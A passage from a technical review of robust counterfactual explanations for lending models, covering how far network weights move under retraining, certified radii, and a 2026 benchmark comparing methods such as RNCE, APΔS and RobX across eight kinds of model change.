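The variance matters if the lender deploys a single network drawn from the distribution instead of the average. With an average score of 0.95, up to 10% of the networks could still classify the counterfactual as refused. A variance of at most 0.01 lowers that limit to less than 5%, again by Cantelli's inequality.

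PSCE does not always find a counterfactual that meets its own conditions. When Duell and Fan compared it with two other Bayesian methods, they counted every output, whether or not it met the conditions. With Bayesian networks, between 86.8% and 100% of PSCE's outputs were valid, depending on the dataset, and its outputs were closer to real data than the other methods' on all five datasets. As with Jiang and colleagues' loop, the lender has to check each counterfactual before relying on the bound.

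## How far weights move when a model is retrained

A lender has to choose the radius $\delta$ before it knows the next model's weights, so a certificate's usefulness depends on how far retraining moves the weights.

### Different weights, same decisions

Reordering the neurons within each hidden layer leaves every score unchanged, so a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has $(32!)^2$ equivalent orderings, or about $7 \times 10^{70}$. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ also leaves every score unchanged, because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$.

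Rescaling does, however, change which counterfactuals can have a certificate. Take the toy network $\sigma(\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2))$ with its biases fixed at zero, and scale both hidden neurons by $c$. For counterfactuals like those above, where the hidden values stay positive, the lowest margin in the box is

$$x_1 - x_2 - \delta\left(c + \frac{2}{c}\right)(x_1 + x_2).$$

The point $(2.71, 2)$ has a certificate up to a radius of 0.05 at $c = 1$ but only up to 0.015 at $c = 10$, although the two networks give every applicant the same score. Meyer and colleagues use relative radii, which are a fixed fraction of each layer's norm. These remove the effect if all the neurons in a layer have the same scaling factor, but not if only one neuron is rescaled.

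Gradient training has little tendency to rescale neurons. Let $w$ be the weights and bias into a neuron and $v$ the weights out of it. The loss $\ell(cw, v/c)$ is the same for every $c$, so its derivative at $c = 1$ is zero:

$$w \cdot \nabla_w \ell \;-\; v \cdot \nabla_v \ell \;=\; 0 .$$

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the direction of rescaling, and very small gradient steps leave $\lVert w \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2$ unchanged. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, so it doesn't keep this difference exactly constant. But an incremental update starts with the base model's ordering and scaling, and a short update is unlikely to change them much. There is no reason to expect a network trained from new random weights to share either.

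### Aligning neurons before measuring

A lender can partly correct for these symmetries by matching the changed model's neurons to the base model's before measuring the distance. If any reordered or rescaled version of the changed model lies in the box, every certificate for that box also holds for the changed model, because both versions give the same scores. For one hidden layer, finding the ordering with the smallest maximum difference is a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly. It is harder with more layers, because the best order in one layer depends on the order in the next.

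Aligning neurons probably helps little when small networks start from independent random weights. If two neurons each have 30 incoming weights drawn uniformly between $-a$ and $a$, the chance that all 30 pairs of weights differ by less than $a/2$ is about 2 in 100 billion. Two layers of 32 such neurons have only 1,024 pairs between them, so a close match is very unlikely unless training brings the neurons together.

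Starting each retraining from the same initial weights is simpler, and Kostrzewa and Zięba did this for most of their retrained models. They suggest reporting weight distance only when the parameters are aligned. The measurements below compare raw weights.

### Two procedures for choosing the radius

Jiang and colleagues propose separate procedures for incremental and complete retraining. In both, the lender trains the base model on half of its data and treats the other half as data that arrives later.

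For incremental retraining, they continued training the base model on part of the second half of the data, recorded the largest change in any weight or bias, and averaged it over five runs. Training on a tenth of the second half gave the larger radii in their comparison of methods, which ranged from about 0.04 on HELOC to 0.091 on consumer credit. As they used more of the new data, the distances rose with slight fluctuations, up to about 0.3. A developer who knows how fast new data come in could use such a curve to estimate how long a certificate should last.

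The average is a poor choice for a guarantee because, unless all five distances are equal, at least one of the five models lies outside the resulting box. Kostrzewa and Zięba instead use the maximum distance over ten updates, which at least covers the updates they measured.

For complete retraining, Jiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to bound the weight change, since the distance can be arbitrarily large. They tune the radius on a validation set instead:

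1. Train ten new models from scratch, five of them on both halves of the data and five on the first half with 1% of the records missing.
2. Generate certified counterfactuals for the validation set, starting with a small $\delta$.
3. Check whether all of them are valid on all ten models.
4. If any fail, raise $\delta$ and generate the counterfactuals again.

If the new data are not yet available, the lender can use only the models with missing records.

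This procedure gave a validated radius of 0.02 on all four datasets, which matched the distance the weights moved after incremental training on only 2% of the second half. The validated radius is smaller than the incremental radius because it reflects how much safety margin the counterfactuals needed rather than how far the weights moved.

The linear example with 100 features, all equal to 1, shows how large the difference can be. A certificate at $\delta = 0.02$ requires a margin of 2. Suppose instead that retraining changes each weight independently by an amount drawn uniformly from $[-s, s]$. The margin then has a standard deviation of $5.8s$, and a counterfactual needs a margin of about 1.5 standard deviations to have an even chance of surviving ten such models. A margin of 2 gives it that chance at $s = 0.23$, more than eleven times the certified radius.

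Jiang and colleagues rightly take their small validated radius as a sign that certificates are conservative. But the proof covers the ten models used to choose that radius only if their weights happen to fall within it. For complete retraining, the only evidence is therefore how often counterfactuals stayed valid when tested on those ten models.

For logistic regression, the order was reversed on two datasets. The incremental radius was smaller than the validated radius on both criminal recidivism (0.01 versus 0.08) and HELOC (0.019 versus 0.07). At the incremental radius, 98.8% of RNCE's counterfactuals on HELOC survived retraining, so the box was slightly too small even to ensure that all of them survived.

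The number of new records may explain much of this. A tenth of the second half is about 310 records for recidivism, 490 for HELOC, 2,440 for census income and 5,780 for consumer credit. The incremental radii for logistic regression rise in the same order: 0.01, 0.019, 0.063 and 0.079. A short update on a few hundred records moves the weights very little, even if complete retraining would move them far. A logistic regression also has few weights, so random changes cancel each other out less and a typical change comes closer to the worst case.

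### Measured changes after complete retraining

In their survival tests, Marzari and colleagues also recorded the largest weight change between the base network and the retrained one. The table lists the certified radius they used for the exact MILP loop.

| Dataset | Certified radius | Largest measured change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| Air pollution | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
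| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| Consumer credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 26 |

The counterfactuals from the exact loop remained valid under all of these changes. Perhaps only a few weights moved far, or many did and their effects cancelled. The maximum weight change is consistent with both explanations, and in a network with several hundred parameters it may be far above the typical change. Distinguishing between them would require the distribution of weight changes and the drop in each counterfactual's margin.

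Kostrzewa and Zięba measured networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. When they trained models on bootstrap samples from independent starting weights, the largest difference from the base model was 0.62 to 0.71 on breast cancer data and 0.89 to 0.96 on diabetes data. When they ran APΔS at these radii, it found no counterfactual in any of 30 cases (five inputs and three base models per dataset). The trial was deliberately small, but the result isn't surprising, because the random changes were probably larger than most of the weights and many sampled networks would have had little in common with the base model.

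Much of the distance probably came from the starting weights. The base networks trained for at most 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so training moved each weight by roughly 0.3 at most. Under a common default, the starting weights of a neuron with $n$ inputs lie between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. If these networks used it, two sets of starting weights could differ by up to 0.37 in the first layer for the 30 breast cancer features, and by up to 0.71 for the 8 diabetes features. The larger starting range would also explain why the distances were larger on the diabetes data.

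All these figures come from experiments on public datasets, and none measures how far a deployed lending model's weights move between releases.

### Learning rate times number of steps

For incremental updating, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured much smaller changes, between 0.0075 and 0.050. They made ten copies of each base model and trained each copy for one pass over a resample of the reserved data, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of eight records. They set the radius to the largest change in any weight across the ten copies.

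Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. If a weight's gradient stays the same, the weight moves by the learning rate at each step. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore a rough upper limit on its total movement.

| Dataset | New records | Steps | Rate times steps | Measured radius |
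|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.0075–0.0077 |
| Diabetes | 76 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.0096–0.0098 |
| Wine quality | 649 | 82 | 0.082 | 0.034–0.050 |
| HELOC | 829 | 104 | 0.104 | 0.047–0.049 |

On the two small datasets, the measured radius is 94% to 98% of this limit. At least one weight moved in the same direction at almost every step, so the radius mostly reflects the training schedule. A lender that doubled the learning rate or made two passes would get nearly twice the radius from the same data.

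In the longer runs, the gradients changed sign more often, so some of the movement cancelled out. If the signs were completely random, a typical weight would move by about the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, or 0.010 after 104 steps. The largest movement among the 1,761 weights and biases of the HELOC network would then be about 0.04, not far below the measured value.

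Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that a radius is meaningful only relative to the process that produced it. They ran RNCE in their own benchmark with a radius of 0.005, which would be too small to cover the largest of these one-pass updates on any of the four datasets.

An Adam step can exceed the learning rate when the gradient suddenly grows, so the learning rate is not a strict limit on step size. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the eighth step to 1.03 times the learning rate, the 104th to 2.3 times, and any later step to 7.3 times. Plain gradient descent has no comparable limit, because its steps are proportional to the gradient.

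### What a cap on updates can guarantee

A lender can enforce a radius instead of predicting one, by moving any weights that leave the box back into it, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do. This works with any optimiser and any data.

Applicants receive their counterfactuals at different times, so each certificate has its own base model and its own box. Suppose the lender updates its model monthly and promises that each counterfactual will stay valid for a year. If it caps the change in every weight at $\delta/12$ per update, no weight can move by more than $\delta$ over any twelve consecutive updates, so every certificate holds for its full year, whenever it was issued.

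At $\delta = 0.05$, the monthly cap is 0.0042, or about four Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.001. A single pass over the HELOC update data moved some weights by up to 0.049, so a radius of 0.05 would cover only one such update. A less restrictive method is to store every base model with outstanding promises and keep the new weights inside all of their boxes. A weight that rises one month and falls the next then uses up less of its range, because opposite changes cancel.

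The lender must also not change anything outside the network that affects the decision. Raising the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 has the same effect as lowering the output bias by 0.20, which is ten times the validated radius of 0.02. If the lender changes its income scale so that 1 stands for £110,000 instead of £100,000, an income of £70,000 enters the model as 0.64 instead of 0.7, and the applicant could be refused even though no weight has changed.

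A cap of this size effectively rules out retraining from new random weights. It also keeps the model from adapting quickly when the economy changes, which may be when the lender most needs a new model. I therefore expect caps to suit frequent small updates between larger revisions, with the promises set to expire before each revision.

### Bounds for regularised convex models

Assumptions about the training data can also yield a radius. This is easiest for logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ penalty, whose training objective is

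$$L(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \phi(\theta; z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the logistic loss on record $z_i$. The penalty gives the objective a single minimum, so the starting weights and the order of the data don't matter if training runs to the end.

Suppose $k$ of the $n$ records change. The length of each record's gradient is at most $R$, the largest Euclidean norm of an extended input $(x, 1)$. At the old optimum $\theta$ the old objective has zero gradient, so the gradient of the new objective is at most $2kR/n$ in length. Because of the penalty, the gradient grows by at least $\lambda$ per unit of distance from the new optimum $\theta'$. Therefore

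$$\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{2kR}{n\lambda} .$$

The dual-norm rule for $p = 2$ turns this distance directly into a certificate that holds for every allowed change of the data.

The bound is useful only for small changes or strong penalties. With 21 features between 0 and 1, $R$ is at most 4.7. For 10,000 records and $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing one record moves the weights by at most 0.094, but replacing 100 raises the limit to 9.4, which is probably larger than the weights themselves. The bound could cover one customer's request to delete their data, but not a year of new loans.

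### Bounds on gradient training

A neural network's training loss has no single minimum, so a bound on the weights has to follow training step by step. Sosnin and colleagues derive their provable ranges for the weights this way, with a method they call Abstract Gradient Training. At each step, the method bounds the gradient over all the weights currently in range and all the allowed versions of the data, then updates the ranges.

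*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) explains how to bound the gradients, using linear bounds for the forward pass and interval arithmetic for the backward pass. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states the guarantee for adding or removing up to $k$ people's records. *FullCert* (2024) also carries a set of possible weights through training.

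The ranges can widen quickly. Suppose an attacker or a data correction can replace $k$ records in every batch of $b$, no record contributes more than $\kappa$ to any entry of the gradient, and the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit change in the weights, all in the maximum norm. With learning rate $\alpha$, the half-width $r_t$ of the ranges after $t$ steps satisfies a recursion of the form

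$$r_{t+1} = (1 + \alpha M)\, r_t + \frac{2\alpha k \kappa}{b} .$$

If $\alpha M = 0.01$, a small uncertainty grows 2.7-fold over 100 steps and about 21,000-fold over 1,000. Real training may shrink it instead, because on a convex loss the gradient pulls a displaced weight back towards the minimum. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this effect because it treats the weight and its gradient as unrelated and adds their ranges. Sosnin and colleagues also describe polytopes, which can represent dependencies between weights, and mixed-integer encodings, which are tighter still but take far more computation.

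The bounds apply when the order of the data, the starting weights and the training settings all stay fixed. Relaxing these conditions takes more computation and loosens the bounds. The method therefore suits a lender that repeats the same training run after deleting a few records. It doesn't cover a new random seed, and a year of new data would change so many records that the bounds would probably be too loose to certify anything.

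Sosnin and colleagues make a related criticism of research on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular people's data from a trained model. Existing unlearning certificates bound the distance between parameters, which doesn't directly guarantee anything about predictions. Passing a specific input through the derived box gives a guarantee about the prediction for that input.

### Ellipsoids shaped by the data

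A box lets every weight move equally far, even if the training data pin some weights down much more precisely than others. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, replace it with an ellipsoid of nearly optimal models. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and approximate it by

$$\tfrac12\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \varepsilon .$$

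Here $\hat\theta$ is the base model and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, which measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. In a direction with curvature $h$, the weights can move by up to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h}$, so they can move ten times as far where the curvature is a hundredth as large.

A change of coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball, and the dual-norm rule then gives an exact test for a linear model. The counterfactual $x'$, extended with a 1 for the bias, is valid for every model in the ellipsoid precisely when

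$$\hat\theta \cdot x' \;-\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x'^\top H^{-1} x'} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid for least squares with an $\ell_2$ penalty, but only approximately one for logistic regression. Some logistic regression models with an equally low loss may therefore lie outside the ellipsoid and have no guarantee. The paper's formula for $H$ omits the factor of $1/n$ that its averaged loss requires in the data term. With 10,000 records, using the formula as printed could make the ellipsoid up to 100 times too narrow.

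One way to choose $\varepsilon$ is to use sampling theory. Suppose the lender retrains a logistic regression on a new sample of $n$ people from the same population. If the model is correctly specified, $n$ is large and the penalty is small, the new model's excess loss on the old data is approximately distributed as $\chi^2_d/n$, where $\chi^2_d$ is a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom and $d$ is the number of weights, including the bias. With 22 weights and 5,000 records, $\varepsilon = 0.0068$ covers 95% of such retrainings. This is one of the few cases where the shape and size of the set follow from how retraining works, but the calculation is invalid if the population changes.

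The ellipsoid's worst-case guarantee requires a margin 5.8 times the standard deviation of the margin after retraining, because it must hold for all possible counterfactuals at once. A margin of 1.64 times that standard deviation would give one particular counterfactual a 95% chance of surviving.

For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues freeze all the layers except the last and apply the test to that layer's inputs, so the guarantee covers only changes to the last layer. In their tests on FICO's home equity data, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals stayed valid on every network retrained with a new seed, at an average Euclidean distance of 3.53. All of the interval abstraction's counterfactuals also stayed valid, at a distance of 4.00, while 83% of T-Rex's did, at 3.12. On German credit data, 98% to 100% of each method's counterfactuals stayed valid, at distances of 3.45 to 3.48.

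ElliCE's main advantage was speed. It took 1.8 seconds on the home equity data, compared with 242 for the interval abstraction. But retraining with a new seed changes every layer, so the guarantee, which covers only changes to the last layer, did not apply to the networks in this test. Turbal and colleagues had also tuned each method for validity and robustness on a validation set, which partly explains the high survival rates.

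## One benchmark across eight kinds of model change

Survival rates from different papers cannot be compared. On HELOC, for example, ROAR's counterfactuals survived retraining 100% of the time in tests by Jiang and colleagues, 92.6% in tests by Hamman and colleagues, and about 59% in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*. On diabetes data, Marzari and colleagues measured 14% and Stępka and colleagues about 41%.

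These tests used different implementations, settings and changed models. ROAR and Robust Bayesian Recourse (RBR) were tested on models retrained on shifted data, APΔS on models retrained on a single enlarged dataset, and BetaRCE on models retrained with new data, settings or architectures. Researchers also disagree on whether a request that yields no valid counterfactual should lower the score. In July 2026, Furman et al. wrote in *CEL* that the field still lacked a fully controlled, standardised benchmark for counterfactuals.

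In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba published a benchmark that tests eight methods on the same changed networks. Their own method, CROCE, is not among the eight.

### The design

The benchmark uses four datasets with only numeric features: breast cancer (569 records), diabetes (768), wine quality (6,497) and HELOC (8,291). Kostrzewa and Zięba split each dataset into 50% for training, 10% to represent data that arrive later, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. On each dataset, they trained five base networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, identical except for their random starting weights. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 97% on breast cancer and 72% to 74% on the other datasets.

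For each base network, each method then generated one counterfactual for each of up to 250 test records that had received the unfavourable decision, 3,093 requests in all. For each base network, 200 changed networks, 25 from each of eight families, then classified these fixed counterfactuals. No method had access to the changed networks during its search or tuning.

The table describes the families. The last two columns compare the changed networks with their base networks on the test data, averaged over the four datasets.

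| Family | What changes | Decisions changed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | training data drawn again with replacement | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| Architecture | number and width of layers | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| New initialisation | random starting weights | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Training configuration | optimiser, learning rate, weight decay | 3.10% | 0.028 |
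| Data addition | 25% to 100% of the reserved new data added | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% of training records removed | 1.87% | 0.014 |
| Bounded perturbation | random weight changes of at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.007 |

Comparing models by their decisions and scores works even when the architecture changes and the distance between weights is undefined. Every family except new initialisation reuses the base network's random seed, which isolates the effect of each change. A lender that changed the data, the seed and the settings at once might therefore see more failures than any single family produces.

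Kostrzewa and Zięba measure three rates separately. Coverage is the share of requests for which a method returns an altered input. Base validity is the share of those inputs that the base network approves. The survival rate is the share of these valid counterfactuals that remain valid after the model changes. Multiplying the three gives end-to-end robustness, the share of requests that lead to a counterfactual that is valid both before and after an average change.

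The distinction matters for ROAR on wine quality. ROAR returned an answer to every request, but the base network classified only 72.8% of those answers as the desired outcome. Of these, 93.1% survived on average, so the end-to-end figure is $1 \times 0.728 \times 0.931 = 67.8\%$. ROAR looks almost as good as RNCE on survival rate alone, but its end-to-end figure is worse than that of returning the nearest training example that the network classifies as the desired outcome.

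### Survival by kind of change

On the breast cancer dataset, 94% of APΔS counterfactuals survived bounded perturbations, but only 16% survived a change of architecture and 11% a new initialisation. RBR's survival ranged from 62% under bootstrap retraining to 98% under bounded perturbations. The plain gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, which has no protection against model change, still reached 96% under bounded perturbations but fell to 50% under a new initialisation. Certificates for bounded weight changes therefore cover the kind of model change that invalidated the fewest counterfactuals here.

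A family of model changes that alters under 5% of decisions on test records can still invalidate half of a method's counterfactuals. Most test records lie well away from the decision boundary, while the gradient search produces counterfactuals close to it.

The table gives the average survival rate over all eight families, followed by the distance. Distance is the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation. The balanced version of RobX uses a lower threshold than the strict one.

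| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.8%, 1.157 | 58.6%, 0.447 | 60.2%, 0.306 | 52.1%, 0.435 |
| Nearest approved training example | 94.8%, 1.554 | 85.9%, 1.201 | 82.0%, 0.719 | 83.1%, 0.858 |
| RBR | 77.1%, 1.097 | 81.7%, 0.538 | 76.5%, 0.331 | 66.8%, 0.487 |
| ROAR | 94.9%, 1.232 | 93.2%, 1.314 | 93.1%, 0.407 | 92.7%, 0.477 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.689 | 83.5%, 0.276 | 95.7%, 0.236 | 94.7%, 0.363 |
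| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.860 | 99.3%, 1.132 | 97.1%, 0.528 | 97.8%, 0.920 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.571 | 97.9%, 1.336 | 98.9%, 0.857 | 99.2%, 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9%, 1.917 | 100.0%, 1.358 | 99.9%, 0.802 | 100.0%, 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0%, 2.616 | 100.0%, 2.316 | 100.0%, 1.300 | 100.0%, 1.367 |

RobX is the most consistent method, with a survival rate of at least 99.4% in every combination of dataset and family. The lowest survival rate was above 95% for RNCE and above 91% for BetaRCE.

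APΔS always found the closest counterfactuals. On wine quality and HELOC, they also survived about 95% of model changes, compared with 52% to 60% for those from the gradient search. Its poor result on breast cancer is probably due to its small radius there, about 0.008, compared with 0.034 to 0.050 on the two larger datasets. Survival was much higher on the larger datasets, but the cause is uncertain because there were only four datasets and they differ in many other ways.

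The small certified radius also explains why APΔS fell short of the 99.5% that its certificate might suggest under bounded perturbations on breast cancer. The benchmark used 25 perturbed networks, five at each radius of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Three of these radii exceed the certified one, so 15 of the networks were outside the certified box.

### Timeouts, fresh samples and running time

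APΔS had 30 seconds for each request and timed out on 43 of the 3,093. Most of these timeouts were on the breast cancer dataset, where 9.6% of requests got no answer. The rate there varied so much across the five base networks that one network must account for nearly all of the dataset's timeouts, with about 45% of its requests unanswered. Whether a lender can rely on the method may therefore depend on its model's initial weights.

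After each search, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested the APΔS counterfactual on a fresh sample of 1,378 perturbed networks. On diabetes, 98.9% of requests ended with a certificate, compared with 85.9% on breast cancer, 85.4% on HELOC and 78.0% on wine quality. On breast cancer, about two thirds of the requests without a certificate timed out. On wine quality, nearly every request got an answer, so more than a fifth of the counterfactuals passed during the search but failed on the fresh networks.

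The counterfactuals that fail may still be good ones, since being invalid on just one of 1,378 networks is enough to fail. If all the wine counterfactuals were equally reliable, this failure rate would mean that each is invalid on about one perturbed network in 5,600, far fewer than the one in 200 that the certificate allows.

Most methods were fast on a laptop. The median time per request was 0.004 seconds for the nearest training example, 0.016 for BetaRCE, 0.03 for balanced RobX, 1.9 for RBR and 2.6 for APΔS. These times exclude preparation, such as training BetaRCE's 32 extra networks. RNCE had the lowest median, 0.0007 seconds, but a mean of 0.26, because its first request for each base network certifies the whole training set. The mean implies that this step takes about 40 seconds.

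### How RobX scores a point

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) introduces RobX, a method developed at JP Morgan for models that combine many decision trees. Such models can change a great deal when the training data hardly change. In one of the paper's tests, removing a single record from the German credit training data invalidated 27% of the nearest counterfactuals. A bound on parameter change makes little sense for these models, so RobX uses only the base model's scores.

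To score a point $x'$, RobX draws 1,000 points around it from a normal distribution, runs the base model on all of them, and subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean:

$$R(x') = \text{mean}\, f(u_i) - \text{sd}\, f(u_i).$$

If all the neighbours score 0.7, $R(x')$ is 0.7. If half score 0.9 and half score 0.5, the mean is still 0.7 but $R(x')$ is 0.5. A counterfactual passes if $R(x')$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If it fails, RobX moves it step by step towards each of several nearby training examples that pass, stops on each path at the first point that passes, and returns the stopping point closest to the applicant.

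For training examples that pass, Dutta and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of a refusal. It has the same form as the earlier bound from Cantelli's inequality, with $\tau$ in place of the base score. If $\tau = 0.74$ and a training example's score has a standard deviation of at most 0.05 across changed models, the bound is about 4%. The theorem assumes most of what a lender would want to know, namely that the average score after retraining is higher than $R(x')$. The theorem also doesn't cover the points between training examples that RobX often returns.

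In the benchmark, RobX probably works much like a plain threshold on the score. Dutta and colleagues scaled features from 0 to 1 and drew neighbours with a standard deviation of 0.1. Kostrzewa and Zięba kept the 0.1 but standardised the features, so the neighbours lie only a tenth of a feature's standard deviation away. Scores should vary little over such a small neighbourhood, so $R(x')$ should be close to the base network's score.

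The balanced threshold was the median of $R$ among training examples of the favourable class, about 0.74 on HELOC. A counterfactual that meets this threshold starts at least 0.24 above the cutoff of 0.5, and bootstrap retraining moves scores by only 0.039 on average, so near-perfect survival is unsurprising. The strict threshold, about 0.89, raised the distance on HELOC from 0.959 to 1.367, although survival was already near-perfect.

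RobX's counterfactuals survive less often when its threshold is low. Kostrzewa et al. compared the lowest and highest thresholds that still gave a valid counterfactual for every validation record. On HELOC networks retrained on bootstrap samples of other data, survival was 78.6% with the low threshold and 96.8% with the high one, while the $\ell_1$ distance rose from 1.39 to 3.35. With logistic regression, survival rose from 43.3% to 99.6%. They attribute this to poor calibration, meaning that the scores do not match how often the outcomes occur. In tests by Stępka et al., RobX's survival on diabetes and HELOC ranged from 81.4% to 99.8%, depending on the neighbourhood size and the kind of change.

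### The certificate as a safety margin

In the benchmark, RNCE certified its counterfactuals at a radius of 0.005. Of the 200 changed networks for each base network, only the 10 perturbed by 0.001 or 0.005 are certain to fall within that radius. Yet the counterfactuals survived between 97.9% and 99.2% of all changes. The proof cannot explain this survival rate, which Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute to their retraining procedures. They warn that another way of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

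To pass the check, a point must score some way above 0.5, because it has to withstand the worst case in the box. The effects of real weight changes partly cancel, so this margin also helps the point withstand changes that the proof doesn't cover.

The margin doesn't have to be large. If retraining changed a counterfactual's score by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a mean absolute size of 0.039, the figure for bootstrap samples, a base score of 0.61 would be enough for the counterfactual to survive 99% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real changes may not average zero at a counterfactual.

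Comparing RNCE with the nearest approved training example isolates the effect of RNCE's check, because both methods choose from the same records. On HELOC, the check reduced failures under model changes from 16.9% to 0.8% and increased distance by about 10%, from 0.858 to 0.948. Failures fell from 18.0% to 1.1% on wine quality, with 19% more distance, and from 14.1% to 2.1% on diabetes, with 11% more. On breast cancer, they fell from 5.2% to 1.5%, with 1% more distance.

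Most of RNCE's distance thus comes from requiring a real training example, and the certificate adds little. Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) found the same in *RobustX* on a small radar dataset. At a radius of 0.005, 51.6% of the nearest approved examples already passed the check. Requiring every chosen example to pass raised the average Euclidean distance only from 5.76 to 6.03. They did not retrain the network.

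These results suggest that the certificate helps counterfactuals survive model changes mainly by acting as a safety margin. If so, other methods that require a margin should do about as well, and in the benchmark RobX does. On HELOC and diabetes, its counterfactuals survived slightly more changes than RNCE's at nearly the same distance, and on wine quality they were both closer and more robust. RobX needed clearly more distance only on breast cancer, at 1.917 against RNCE's 1.571.

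The earlier tests by Jiang and colleagues support the same conclusion. ST-CE, whose stability score is much like RobX's, matched RNCE's survival rate on HELOC, although most of ST-CE's counterfactuals had no certificate. On the other three datasets, its survival rate was close to RNCE's and at least 98.7%.

An even simpler way to add a margin is to require a higher score from the base model. Dutta and colleagues tried this on HELOC, using a method that searches for the nearest counterfactual of a tree ensemble. Raising the required score from 0.5 to 0.7 increased survival from 29.5% to 92.2%, but it also increased the $\ell_1$ distance from 0.21 to 0.59, and about half of the resulting counterfactuals were outliers. A required score of 0.8 gave 100% survival, but about 85% of the counterfactuals were outliers. RobX also reached 100% survival from the same starting points, at a distance of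 1.52, and nearly all its counterfactuals were inliers. Moving towards real records, as RobX does, seems to matter more for plausibility than for survival.

None of these studies includes the most direct control, which would be to pick the nearest training example whose base score exceeds a threshold, with the threshold set to match RNCE's distance. If those examples survived as often as RNCE's, the proof would add nothing to average survival.

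### Harsher changes than the benchmark's

The benchmark perturbs weights randomly, not adversarially. Turbal and colleagues used harsher tests. They retrained networks, added random noise to the weights, and changed weights adversarially, keeping only networks whose training loss stayed close to the base network's. They counted a counterfactual as robust only if it stayed valid on every test network, which is much stricter than an average survival rate.

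On FICO's home equity data, 100% of the interval-certified method's counterfactuals passed under noise and 96% passed under adversarial changes. For T-Rex, which scores a neighbourhood much as RobX does, the figures were 1% and 0%. But the T-Rex counterfactuals were also about half as far from the original inputs, at 2.77 against 5.70 in the adversarial test. On German credit data, where the distances were similar, 99% of T-Rex's counterfactuals passed, compared with 100% for the certified method. The size of the margin again seems to explain more than whether there is a proof.

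A certificate with too small a radius gave little protection. PROPLACE also certifies its counterfactuals, but on diabetes data only 48% passed under retraining, 19% under noise and 8% under adversarial changes. The retraining figure had a standard error of 48 points across data splits. Turbal and colleagues tuned every method within a time limit, and their own method, ElliCE, did better, with 98% to 99% passing on the same data.

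The September benchmark does not include a change in the population. The reserved new data are a random part of the same dataset, so even adding all of them does not imitate a recession or a new group of applicants. Random label flips come closest, but defaults in a recession would be concentrated among certain borrowers. Dutta and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals should remain valid after such a shift, since a lender may have good reason to withdraw old advice when the economy changes.

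The benchmark's networks are small, and their inputs are all numeric. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test categorical features, fixed features such as age, or whether the counterfactuals look like real people. Their distance measures treat all features as equally easy to change once scaled. In all the experiments, a program edits a record and submits it to another network. An applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may also change their working hours, savings and debts, and end up at a point that no method has checked.
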